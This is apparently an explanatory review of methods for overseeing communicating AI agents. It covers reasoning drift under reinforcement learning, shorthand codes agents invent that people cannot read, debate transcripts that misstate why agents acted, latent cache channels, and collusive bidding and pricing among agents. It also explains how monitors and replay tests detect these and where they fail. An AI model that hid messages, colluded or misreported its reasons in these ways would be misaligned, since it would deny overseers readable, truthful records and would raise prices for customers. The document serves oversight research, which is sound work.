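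Nearly a decade later, *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) still describes attempts to translate private codes as unreliable. It proposes testing agents on the same events and letting them reason only with terms they rarely disagree on. Retests catch terms whose meaning has drifted. The method cut disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. The purchasing company could use such a test to check what Finder and Checker mean by "verified", comparing both agents' answers with ones it knows are correct.

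Designers can also build a code to be easier for people to learn. In experiments reported in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022), people learned the agents' signals faster when related signals had related forms than when each signal was arbitrary. The researchers warn that such signals can still mix up an agent's intention with its location, so a person might learn to respond correctly without knowing which of the two a signal conveys.

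### How readable language drifts

Language-model agents usually write to each other in something like English, but their messages may still need translation because training can change how they use words. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This puts no direct pressure on the model to keep its working readable, unlike training on worked examples, where the model has to imitate the working as well as the answer.

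Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between human language and the model's output. They prove that rewarding only the answer sets no upper limit on drift, while imitation does. They also prove that any limit on drift can be loosened to allow a higher maximum reward, and conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without sacrificing performance.

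That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports in practice. The model with the highest possible reward puts all its probability on one answer per question, which makes this measure of drift infinite even if its written reasoning is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the divergence, but argue that if human-like reasoning were followed by correct answers on problems people get wrong, the words would have changed meaning. They also accept that the proof doesn't establish how much drift a useful level of performance requires.

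Experiments provide more direct evidence. Sullivan and Koller found more drift under reinforcement learning than under imitation when a model had to learn behaviour it could not already produce. They cite DeepSeek's developers, who made a model's reasoning more readable by penalising mixed languages, but found that its performance fell. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which deleting the unreadable parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced performance, so the models apparently relied partly on text that looked like nonsense.

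Separate training runs drifted in different ways, even when they started from the same model and data. A model from one run may therefore be a poor interpreter of a model from another.

Drift is hardest to notice when the words remain ordinary. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a small model wrote about the cost of a dog when the relevant figure was the cost of grooming it. Software that looks for strange text probably wouldn't flag that sentence. These experiments concern a single model's reasoning, but if developers reward a team of agents only for the final result, the reward also does nothing to keep the agents' messages readable.

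### Shorthand that agents agree on

Agents can also change their language while working together, without further training. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents had to treat an imaginary alien. One agent could see the symptoms and apply treatments, and the other had the instructions. Each character in a message used up one second of the available time. The researchers compared budgets of 2,000 and 150 characters per round, and let some pairs discuss their performance between rounds without a limit.

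The agents kept writing English with the large budget, but with the small budget and the discussions, pairs of agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4 developed codes that people could not follow. The researchers measured the messages' perplexity, which is how poorly GPT-2, an older model trained on English, predicted them. Average perplexity rose from 320 with the large budget and no discussions to 1,700 with the small budget and discussions. Agents also used shorthand outside the laboratory, in the July 2026 incident involving 1,200 agents.

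The agents' codes had a kind of grammar, which let them write and understand combinations they had never used before. A list of old messages and their meanings would not cover new combinations, so the overseer needs the rules. The agents had agreed on these rules in the discussions between rounds, so a company that records only the messages sent during a job would miss the best source for decoding them.

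New agents could learn a code without seeing those discussions, just by observing earlier messages and the actions that followed. Even weaker models that never invented a code could do this. An overseer might therefore be able to train a separate model as an interpreter, then test whether it can predict the right treatment from messages it has not seen. Replacing one agent may not remove the code from the team, because even a weaker replacement might learn it the same way.

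High perplexity is a reasonable reason to examine a message more closely, but part numbers and computer code can raise it too. The company can also remove the pressure to abbreviate by giving the agents a generous message budget, which was enough to keep them writing English in these experiments.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A message can be in perfect English and still misreport why an agent acted. Debate between agents is a tempting way to explain a decision because it leaves a transcript of arguments. *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) simulated a courtroom in which a prosecutor, a defender and a judge discussed whether a young offender would be rearrested within three years. The prosecutor and defender each wrote a private strategy before speaking. After each exchange, the judge privately recorded a prediction, a confidence level and reasons, and the system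 logged everything.

Chun and colleagues nevertheless call the transcripts plausible but not faithful. Their main evidence is that the models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy. That is a good reason to distrust the confidence figures, but it does not directly test whether the stated reasons drove the decisions. A badly calibrated judge could still report correctly that a defendant's criminal record decided the case. To test that report, someone would have to change the record and see whether the verdict changed.

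The transcripts can also make a weak method look thorough. The best model in the courtroom was right 76% of the time, but 72% of the people in the data were not rearrested, so always predicting no rearrest would have done nearly as well. Chun and colleagues say the system is for research and should not inform real sentencing or parole.

There is little direct evidence on how often debate transcripts are faithful. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) reviewed earlier critical studies of multi-agent debate and found that they had not measured faithfulness directly. In *AgenticSimLaw*, an overseer can compare the agents' private strategies with their public arguments, though the private text can be unfaithful too.

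Agents' claims to agree with each other need checking too. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) uses a separate model to judge how far a reply supports the other agent's central position. The judge does not see the agent's own rating of its agreement and is told to ignore politeness. If Checker opens with "I agree with Finder" and then raises an objection that would block the order, this method should count the reply as disagreement. It can catch a reply that contradicts its own claim to agree, but not an agent that argues consistently for a position it did not act on.

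### Changing a message and replaying the decision

The most direct test is to change a message, rerun the agents and compare what they do. On Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' platform, a researcher can return to any point in a run, edit a message and let the agents continue. A company can do the same if its records are complete enough to recreate the conditions in which the agents made their decision.

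A test of a message's effect should first replay the original message many times to measure how much the outcome varies without any edit, then replay each edited version the same number of times with everything else fixed. In its comparisons, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) held constant the task, the rules of interaction, the history visible to each agent, and the settings that control the model's randomness.

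Suppose the purchasing company reruns Checker 40 times with each of six versions of Finder's note. The numbers are invented:

| Version of the note | Approvals without a register query |
|---|---|
| Original | 36 of 40 |
| Paraphrase with the same facts and the same confident tone | 35 of 40 |
| Same facts in a neutral tone | 12 of 40 |
| Original with a nonsense licence number | 36 of 40 |
| Original plus "nobody has verified this licence" | 4 of 40 |
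| No note | 1 of 40 |

The note's tone affects Checker's decision, but its exact wording hardly matters. The licence number has no visible effect, so Checker's claim that it approved the supplier because the licence was valid is very doubtful. Checker approves the supplier 90% of the time with the original note and 10% of the time with the version that adds a warning. This is an influence of about 0.53 bits, the same as in the earlier example.

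Paraphrasing a message can also help detect a hidden code. If a careful rewording keeps every fact and the tone but changes what the receiver does, the receiver was responding to something other than the plain meaning. The company should have a person or an unrelated model check the paraphrase, since an accidental change of fact would produce the same result.

The results of deleting a message are harder to interpret. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail when they receive an unfamiliar input, even if the missing message contained nothing useful. Checker's caution in the last row might be a reaction to getting no note. Replacing the note with an ordinary one from another purchase would be a fairer comparison. To test whether a whole channel helps, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with it and another without it.

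The replay should continue past the first changed decision. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* points out that a different action changes the history on which later choices depend. In the purchasing case, a warning in Finder's note might have a large influence on Checker, making it query the register and raise a flag, but no effect on the purchase because Buyer would still place the order.

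A message may have been relevant even if removing or changing it leaves the result the same, because another agent may have supplied the same information. In one example from *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), four agents all answered 49 to an arithmetic problem about painting rooms, and removing one agent did not change the answer. In another case, removing one of five agents changed the team's answer from the correct B to C, even though two of the remaining agents had independently chosen B. When several messages contain the same fact, the company should also try changing all of them at once.

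The company must run these tests on a copy of the system that cannot place real orders. Saved replies from tools will cover most of the agents' queries, but an edited message may prompt a query that was not in the original run. If Checker now looks up the supplier, the company must provide the register's entry as it stood on the day of the purchase, because a licence that had lapsed then may be valid again by the time of the test.

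## Finding coordination that no readable message shows

An overseer can reword a note and rerun the agent that received it only if the agents sent a readable note. Agents can also pass each other internal numerical states that nobody can read, or coordinate their actions without sending anything. An overseer can test for both, but the evidence has to come from experiments and statistics.

### How agents hand over internal states

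A language model produces text one token at a time. For every token it has processed, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. To produce the next token, the layer forms a query, compares it with all the earlier keys to decide how much weight each earlier token should get, and adds up the values using those weights:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

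Here *d* is the length of each query and key. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. What the model has read and written so far affects its next token only through this cache. Copying the cache into a second instance of the same model therefore has much the same effect as having that instance read the text itself.

*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the handover. Agent B first processes its own instructions, which gives it a short cache. The software then adds agent A's cache to it, layer by layer, renumbers A's tokens to follow B's, and lets B continue from there.

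The LatentMAS system, introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), also removes text from each agent's own reasoning. An agent can feed its last internal state back into itself in place of a written token. According to *SkillMem* (2026), a planner, a critic and a refiner can pass their caches from one to the next, and only the last agent writes in words. If the purchasing agents worked this way, Finder's note would not exist. The company could save the cache, but even in a small model such as Qwen3-4B, it holds 576 lists of numbers for every token.

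Sharing caches is attractive mainly because it is faster. Jin and colleagues report that their system used roughly a third to a quarter as many tokens as text-based teams, cut delay by a similar proportion, and was 12.0% to 16.5% more accurate on average than single agents. They also found that irrelevant material did less harm when agents shared caches. When they inserted 25 sentences from unrelated problems into a partial solution, a second agent finished the problem correctly 40% of the time when given the text and 77% of the time when given the cache.

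Agents built on different models need a translator between their caches. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one for six pairings of Qwen3 models in *See What I See, Know What I Think*. When both agents could see the question, sharing translated caches gave better accuracy than sharing text on all three benchmarks used in training, and required less computation by estimate.

### Swapping in another question's cache

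A team that does better with caches has not necessarily used their contents. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this in August by changing which cache reached the receiver. They kept the receiver, its prompt, and the size and numerical format of the cache the same. Their main comparison gave each question either its own cache or one from a different question in the same batch:

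$$\tau=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{own cache})-\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{swapped cache})$$

Each term is the receiver's chance of answering correctly when the experimenter supplies that cache. Both conditions use the same collection of caches, so τ measures how much getting the right one helps the receiver.

In half of the experiment, the receiver needed facts that only the sender had. The sender saw four made-up pairings, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which of the four names went with a given word. These are the results for LatentMAS running on Qwen3-8B:

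| What the receiver got | Correct answers out of 500, in three runs |
|---|---|
| The right cache | 500, 500, 500 |
| A cache from a sender that saw irrelevant pairings | 126, 122, 117 |
| Another question's cache | 53, 60, 53 |
| A cache filled with zeros | 8, 11, 8 |

Guessing among four names would give about 125 correct answers. Receivers given another question's cache did worse than that because they used it, and about 64% of their answers matched the correct choice for the other question. With the right cache, three of the four other models tested also had near-perfect scores, and the fourth, Mistral-Nemo-12B, scored 84% to 86%.

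The other half used standard benchmarks that the receiver could solve without help. Here it made almost no difference whether Qwen3-8B received the right cache:

| Benchmark | Right cache | Another question's cache | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.68% | 93.68% | 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96.60% | 96.96% | −0.36 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 75.20% | 74.80% | +0.40 |

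Cheng and colleagues set a threshold of 2.8 points in advance because the LatentMAS paper had reported an average gain of 2.8% over a text-based version. In all seven tests on Qwen3 models, the benefit of the right cache was statistically below that threshold, and the largest was 1.52 points. Mistral-Nemo showed no benefit, but its results were too uncertain to rule one out.

On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros cut accuracy by 14.7 points, while swapping in another question's cache cut it by only 0.4. Random numbers reduced accuracy to almost nothing. The receiver apparently needed some well-formed cache, but not the one for that question. A test that only blanked the channel would therefore have exaggerated the value of its contents, just as deleting a readable message does.

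Two other systems did worse when the receiver needed the sender's facts. KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache, answered 153 to 165 of 500 questions correctly with the right cache and 111 to 117 with the wrong one. Cache-to-Cache, which translates caches between models, showed no consistent difference between the right and wrong cache. Cheng and colleagues tested only one released configuration of each system, so other versions may work better.

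Chen and colleagues also found that the result depends on what information the receiver already has. When the receiver was given the GSM8K question, it needed only 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values to reach 88.3% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. When it was not given the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

A null result on ordinary work does not prove that a latent channel is idle. LatentMAS's channel made no measurable difference on school mathematics, but it perfectly delivered private facts that one agent had and the other needed. An overseer's test therefore has to include a case where one agent knows something the other does not.

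Experiments can vary a message's source and timing as well as its content. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* separately measures whether it matters that another agent produced the message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) changes when the message arrives while keeping each agent's local inputs fixed.

### Linking a latent message to the next action

An auditor investigating one suspicious decision needs to know which internal state came before it. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, save each monitored state with the same identifier as the receiver's next public action. They then block the message or replace it with a neutral one, keep all other conditions the same, and compare what the receiver does with its original action.

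Their test was a simulated auction in which some bidders had instructions to keep bids low. The monitor scores a message by how far it lowers the expected bid and how much it changes the distribution of bids:

$$S=\max\!\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_q[a]-\mathbb{E}_p[a]\big)+5\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here *a* is the bid, *p* is the distribution of bids when the message is delivered, and *q* is the distribution when it is blocked. If the average bid is 30 credits when the message is blocked and 22 when it is delivered, the first term is 8. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also reflects changes in the distribution that don't change the average.

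With the latent message, bids close to the minimum price were 56 to 63 percentage points more common than under independent bidding for three model families, and 17 points more common for the fourth. The full monitor also checked whether a message looked unusual compared with neutral ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its average score for separating collusive from innocent cases was 0.993 when both agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones.

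Those averages include cases in which the bidders colluded in plain text. A further test, with 25 to 100 bidders, counted only latent collusion. Rerunning the decision with the message blocked or replaced by a neutral one scored a perfect 1.0 on its own at every group size, while the checks for unusual messages scored between 0.5 and 0.67. Almost all the useful evidence therefore came from the reruns, which require access to the model.

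The conditions favoured the monitor because Kaur and colleagues planted the same optimised code in every collusive latent message and told the receiver to expect a private signal and infer its strategic intent. Their results support the method of linking and replaying but are not evidence that agents invent such codes unprompted.

The auction also shows why an overseer should look beyond the most obvious harm. A general instruction to all the bidders reduced the share of very low bids by 29.5 percentage points, but it moved the bids as a whole only 2.9% of the way back to the neutral pattern.

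### Should a company allow only text?

A company could avoid much of this work by requiring its agents to write to each other in words, but the agents would be slower. Kaur and colleagues cite figures in which LatentMAS uses 50% to 80% fewer tokens and responds three to seven times faster than text-based teams.

The loss in accuracy may be small for work the receiver could do alone, judging by Cheng's benchmarks. When the receiver needed private facts, placing them in its prompt as text also gave Qwen3-8B a perfect score. This suggests that text conveys short facts well, though it is not a fair test of text messages because no agent had to decide what to write.

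A text-only rule suits the purchasing agents, because they pass on short facts such as a licence's expiry date, and a few extra seconds per order hardly matter. A company whose agents work through thousands of long documents would lose more under this rule. It might allow latent messages while agents are drafting, and require text whenever one agent authorises another to spend money. Requiring text allows overseers to apply the tests for readable messages, but does not ensure that the messages are true or complete.

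Another compromise is to keep the latent message and have a model summarise it. The summary is also model output, so somebody has to check it. The company can do this by running the receiver many times with the original cache and many times with the summary instead. If Checker approves 90% of orders with the cache and 30% with the summary, the summary has left out something that affects Checker's decisions.

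Similar approval rates would not prove that the summary was accurate, since Checker might approve for a different reason. The company can also change one fact in the sender's input, such as the expiry date, and see whether the summary changes with it.

Keeping the caches for later tests could be expensive. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent communication, rates methods that send the whole cache as the most demanding to transmit. In LatentMAS, the same model and input always produce the same sender cache, so a company could keep the model and input instead and recreate the cache when an auditor needs it.

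### Measuring a match when nothing is sent

The two agents that always choose the same side, left or right, leave no message of any kind to replay. Their records still contain measurable evidence. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, and for an even choice between two sides it is 1 bit:

$$H(X)=-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12=1$$

Two independent agents would have 2 bits between them. These two have only 1, because one agent's choice settles the other's. Their mutual information is the difference:

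$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)=1+1-1=1\text{ bit}$$

This is the largest possible value for two agents with two equally likely choices each. It shows that their actions are related but not why, so an auditor must rule out three innocent explanations before alleging collusion.

Short records tend to exaggerate mutual information by chance. If two agents choose independently among ten equally likely prices for 100 rounds, their records will appear to share about 0.7 bits on average, although the true figure is zero. The auditor can estimate this error by shuffling the order of one agent's rounds many times and recalculating. The original figure should be clearly higher than the shuffled ones before the auditor treats it as a sign of coordination. If prices drift with the season, the auditor should remove the trend first or shuffle whole blocks of rounds, since any two rising series will look related.

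Testing more pairs of agents makes false alarms more likely. A system of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of unrelated pairs would flag about 250 even if no agents were coordinating.

Agents may also match because they respond to the same input. If that input is a coin flip that both can see, it accounts for the whole match. In symbols, where *Z* is the coin,

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=0$$

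The auditor can make this calculation only for recorded inputs. A shared news feed missing from the logs would leave the same trace as secret coordination. Even if the recorded inputs fully explain why the agents matched, that may not rule out deliberate coordination, because the agents' owners could have supplied the coin to make them match.

Copies of one model can choose alike because they share the same training, without reacting to each other, and this effect is harder to remove from the data. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* cites work by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. The auditor can run one agent alone on the same inputs, or replace one of the pair with a different model. If an agent makes the same choices without its original partner, it was not reacting to that partner.

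### Outcomes that only the combination predicts

Mutual information between two agents can be zero even though their combined choices completely determine what happens. Suppose each agent sets a switch to 0 or 1 and a light comes on only if the switches differ:

| Agent A | Agent B | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off |
| 0 | 1 | On |
| 1 | 0 | On |
| 1 | 1 | Off |

If all four rows are equally likely, knowing A's switch leaves the light at even odds, and so does knowing B's. Knowing both settles it. This rule is called exclusive-or. Information theorists divide what two sources reveal about a target *T* into four parts:

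$$I(X_1,X_2;T)=U_1+U_2+R+S$$

*U*<sub>1</sub> is the information available only from the first source, *U*<sub>2</sub> is the information available only from the second, *R* is the redundant information available from either, and *S* is synergy, the information available only from both together. For the light, *S* is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. If the target is instead the side that the two matching agents chose, *R* is 1 bit, because either agent's record gives the answer.

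Synergy can arise without coordination. Two people flipping coins in separate rooms would produce the full bit of synergy if someone wired their coins to this light. So an auditor has to compare the measured synergy with what uncoordinated agents would produce in the same task.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, made such comparisons with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all behave alike tend to get stuck. If the target is 253, for example, ten guesses of 25 make 250 and ten guesses of 26 make 260, so at least one agent has to guess a different number from the others.

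Riedl ran 200 groups of agents under each of three conditions: plain instructions, individual personas, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might guess. One test measured synergy, meaning that two agents' current guesses jointly predicted their next guesses in a way that neither did alone. Synergy was significant compared with shuffled records in 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the persona groups and 18% of the groups told to think about others.

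Agents that all adjust to the same "too high" or "too low" can produce structure in the data without taking account of each other, so those figures don't establish that thinking about others reduces coordination. In a stricter test, Riedl subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that halved the remaining range after each piece of feedback. Only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy.

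That result is suggestive but fragile. With guesses divided into the same three ranges, those groups failed a different test that removed a simple time trend. Riedl attributes the failure to sparse data. The three kinds of group also did not differ significantly in how often they hit the target.

The statistics work better for describing hundreds of groups than for judging one. On another of Riedl's measures, the combined evidence across all groups was very strong, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold. A company normally has one team to judge, so it would need a much longer record or many reruns.

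### Coordination through a shared store

Agents can also affect each other through files or entries they save for their own use. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, from November 2026, tests this route on its own. Four agents had short arithmetic tasks and a store for saving intermediate results. Two of them were each given one number, and both had to report the product of the two numbers' digit sums, so each needed a digit sum that only the other could calculate. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

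With OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, both agents reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got 47 of 50. The researchers then replaced the shared store with a private one for each agent and kept the instructions the same. Joint success fell to zero in both versions. Since only the sharing had changed, this is strong evidence that the shared store made the coordination possible. The replication repeated the study's own experiment and did not test Riedl's results.

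Removing one routine instruction had nearly as large an effect. Without "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. The agents still checked the store once at the start, when it was empty, but didn't check again after their partner had written to it. An overseer comparing two versions of an agent's instructions could easily overlook such a change.

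Other models differed mainly in whether they saved anything. Google's gemini-3.7-flash never wrote to the store in 100 runs of the original version, but it found and used the partner's result every time the researchers put it there in advance. An agent may therefore appear not to coordinate only because there was nothing for it to find.

Counting reads can also produce false alarms. In one set of 50 runs, gpt-5-nano agents read another agent's entry in 17. In most of these, two agents had happened to pick the same name for an entry, such as "calc", and one had overwritten the other's. Excluding reads of names the reader had already used left 2 runs.

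None of this shows that the agents meant to communicate. The gpt-6-astra agents saved their results in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private, which is what agents keeping notes for themselves would do. The study treats access, influence and intent as separate claims. A log can establish access and the private-store experiment establishes influence, but neither establishes intent. The purchasing company should give each agent its own store unless it needs a shared one, and log which agents write and read each entry in any shared store.

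### Comparing what agents say with what they do

If some agents discuss a private plan, an overseer still has to find out whether they carried it out. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured talk and action separately in tasks such as dividing up software jobs. A language model read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers measured actions by regret, which is how much more reward an agent could have earned if it alone had chosen differently.

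They compared the average regret of a chosen group of agents, the coalition, with that of the rest:

$$\text{coalition advantage}=\bar\delta_{\text{others}}-\bar\delta_{\text{coalition}}$$

If the others could each have gained 6 more points and the coalition's members only 2, the coalition's advantage is 4. The measure uses only the agents' choices and rewards, so it can reveal an unfair division even if every message looks innocent.

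The researchers then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude, and repeated the test on 19 models. The average score for collusive talk rose by 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not detect a change in what the agents achieved.

Nakamura and colleagues also report that 58% of the models (11 of 19) had a positive change in advantage, which they describe as action-based collusion. Random variation around zero could easily produce that result. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a significant increase when they ran it 50 times, but they had picked it for those runs because its first result was high.

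The mismatch was clearest among agents instructed to collude. Some planned to favour each other but then chose actions that did not help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A group of Kimi-K2 agents failed to take better available jobs even when allowed to choose first. An overseer who read only their conversations would have overestimated the harm.

The conversation scores need checking, because their rank correlation with the median of three people's ratings was 0.67 for a simple question about whether collusion occurred, but only 0.37 and 0.42 for two more detailed questions about manipulation. The private channel also let the two agents send more messages, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the extra messages. And the researchers knew which agents to compare, whereas an overseer may have to search for the coalition first.

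### Prices that rise without a message

The classic case of coordination without messages comes from economics. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning. This method tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each. The programs could see past prices but had no way to send messages and no instruction to cooperate. The economists measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

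$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit, π<sup>N</sup> is the profit under ordinary competition, and π<sup>M</sup> is the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopoly. The programs' profits typically settled 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

High prices alone could have had other causes, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its own price, and both gradually returned to the high level. A seller that undercut its rival therefore usually lost more than it gained, which is how a human cartel can hold together without a contract. The rival's retaliatory price cut is much better evidence of coordination than a correlation between prices.

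Other researchers have questioned how often such an explanation is needed. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the high prices in their simulations to programs that had not explored enough alternatives. Programs that stop searching too early can get stuck at a high price without punishing anyone.

Language models do not need the long training that Q-learning does. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents running on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high prices went, and the agents' concern about starting a price war helped keep prices high. In simulations by Lin and colleagues (2024), language-model agents divided the products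 among themselves.

An auditor could repeat Calvano's intervention on copies of two rival firms' bidding agents. The auditor would cut one agent's price, keep costs, demand and news the same, and watch whether the other agent retaliates and later returns to the old price. A single matching cut would prove little, because ordinary competitors also respond to a cheaper rival. If the second agent charges the same high price whatever its rival does, a shared model or shared data is a more likely explanation than an understanding between the two. The firms would still have a problem to fix, because customers would pay the high price in either case.

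## Explaining how the agents act together

An overseer may know that the agents' choices are linked but still be unable to predict what the team will do next. To do so, the overseer needs a description of the joint policy that a person can follow. Researchers have developed such descriptions for trained teams of robots, robots that follow planned routes, and language models that deliberate in a group.

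### Summarising what a trained team usually does

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start with agents that have learned to work together by trial and error. The joint policy covers far too many situations to read through, so their method builds a smaller model of it and summarises that:

1. The user lists yes-or-no facts that matter, such as whether a robot has detected a victim or finished clearing an obstacle. If two situations have the same answers for every robot, the method treats them as one abstract state.
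2. Software watches the trained team act and counts how often each abstract state leads to each other one. These frequencies serve as probabilities.
3. The software finds the most probable path from the start to a state in which the team has completed every task.
4. It goes along that path and notes who completes which task. Robots that receive a reward for the same task at the same step count as partners.

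A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the software can use a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map:

$$\arg\max_\rho\prod_t p_t=\arg\min_\rho\sum_t(-\log p_t)$$

In one example with a drone and two ground robots, the model had 63 states and 577 possible moves between them. The most probable path had 8 states, and the final chart had three columns, one for each completed task.

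### A search-and-rescue team

Suppose a drone and two rovers carry out 100 practice runs. Clearing an obstacle takes both rovers, and rescuing a victim takes the drone and one rover. In 95 runs, the rovers clear the obstacle first. The drone then rescues the victim with Rover 2 in 76 of those runs and with Rover 1 in the other 19. In the remaining five runs, the robots complete neither task because Rover 1 waits at the obstacle for help, Rover 2 waits beside the victim for the drone, and the drone waits for the obstacle to be cleared.

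The most probable path has a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and gives this chart:

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | – | Rescue victim |
| Rover 1 | Clear obstacle | – |
| Rover 2 | Clear obstacle | Rescue victim |

The chart shows an overseer who works with whom and in what order, but it omits the deadlock. The third step of the method considers only paths that end with every task complete, so the chart would look the same even if the deadlock were common, occurring in 60 of 100 runs. An overseer should therefore ask how many runs followed the charted path and how many never finished. Working out which robot caused the deadlock is a separate problem.

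The most probable path can also be fairly unlikely. If a path has 23 steps and each has a probability of 90%, the team will follow the whole path only about 9% of the time. A different order of tasks might even be more common overall, with its probability spread over many slightly different paths.

### Asking "when", "why not" and "what"

Boggess and colleagues also let users ask the model questions. These examples come from the material they showed to participants in their user study:

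| Kind of question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When does Robot III rescue Victim A? | When Robot III and at least one other robot detect the victim |
| Why don't Robots I and II remove Obstacle B here? | Because neither of them detects it |
| What does Robot III do when it doesn't detect Victim A? | Most likely, it moves |

To answer a "when" question, the software separates the states in which the robots take the action from those in which they don't. It then finds the shortest logical condition that distinguishes the two groups and uses a template to turn it into a sentence. For a "why not" question, it compares the situation asked about with the states in which the robots do act. For a "what" question, it reports the most frequent relevant action, so the answer leaves out rare actions, as the chart does.

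The software uses only the robots and facts relevant to the question, which it selects using the designers' knowledge of which tasks need which partners. Without this filter, answering "when" and "why not" questions about four search-and-rescue robots took more than an hour. With it, every test took less than four seconds, including one with 19 warehouse robots. But an answer that names a partner may partly reflect the designers' assumptions. For example, if Rover 2 had learned to wait for smoke before helping with the rescue, a filter that excluded the fire as irrelevant would hide this.

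A later method, presented in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023), lets users ask about less likely behaviour. They propose an order of tasks, such as the rovers clearing the obstacle and Rover 1 then helping with the rescue. A program searches every path in the model and answers yes if any of them fits. If none does, it runs the policy again from the states where the team had got furthest through the proposed order, then repeats the search. If it still finds no match, it explains what prevented the proposed order, such as a task that needed a second robot.

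The reliability of a "no" depends on the sampling, as Boggess and colleagues acknowledge. A "yes" can also be misleading because the model merges similar situations. A path through the model can join the beginning of one run to the end of another, even if the robots never behaved that way in a single run. A query is a list of completed tasks, so an overseer can't use one to ask about a deadlock in which the robots complete nothing.

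### When the order is only partly known

The 2022 method assumes that software can observe all the robots in sync. But many robots follow their own policies, see only what is nearby and share no clock, so their records show only part of the order of events. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises each run of such a team with a Hasse diagram, which has an arrow between two tasks only if the records show which came first.

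Suppose the drone in the rescue team also puts out a fire, and the three records read as follows:

- Drone: fire, victim
- Rover 1: obstacle
- Rover 2: obstacle, victim

The software creates one point for each task and labels it with the robots that took part. It then draws an arrow from each task to the next one in the same robot's record, and removes any arrow that the others already imply. Rover 2 handled the obstacle before the victim, and the drone handled the fire before the victim, so the obstacle and the fire both come before the victim. No robot handled both the fire and the obstacle, so there is no arrow between them. A chart with numbered columns would have to put one of them first or make them look simultaneous.

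If an overseer asks what happens after the rovers clear the obstacle, the answer is now that the team rescues the victim next and *may* also fight the fire. Answers to "when" questions likewise separate what must happen first from what may need to happen first. An overseer could easily misread "may need to", which means that the order is unknown. The fire might have nothing to do with the obstacle. Even "must" describes a pattern in the sampled runs and doesn't prove that the robots would fail without that condition.

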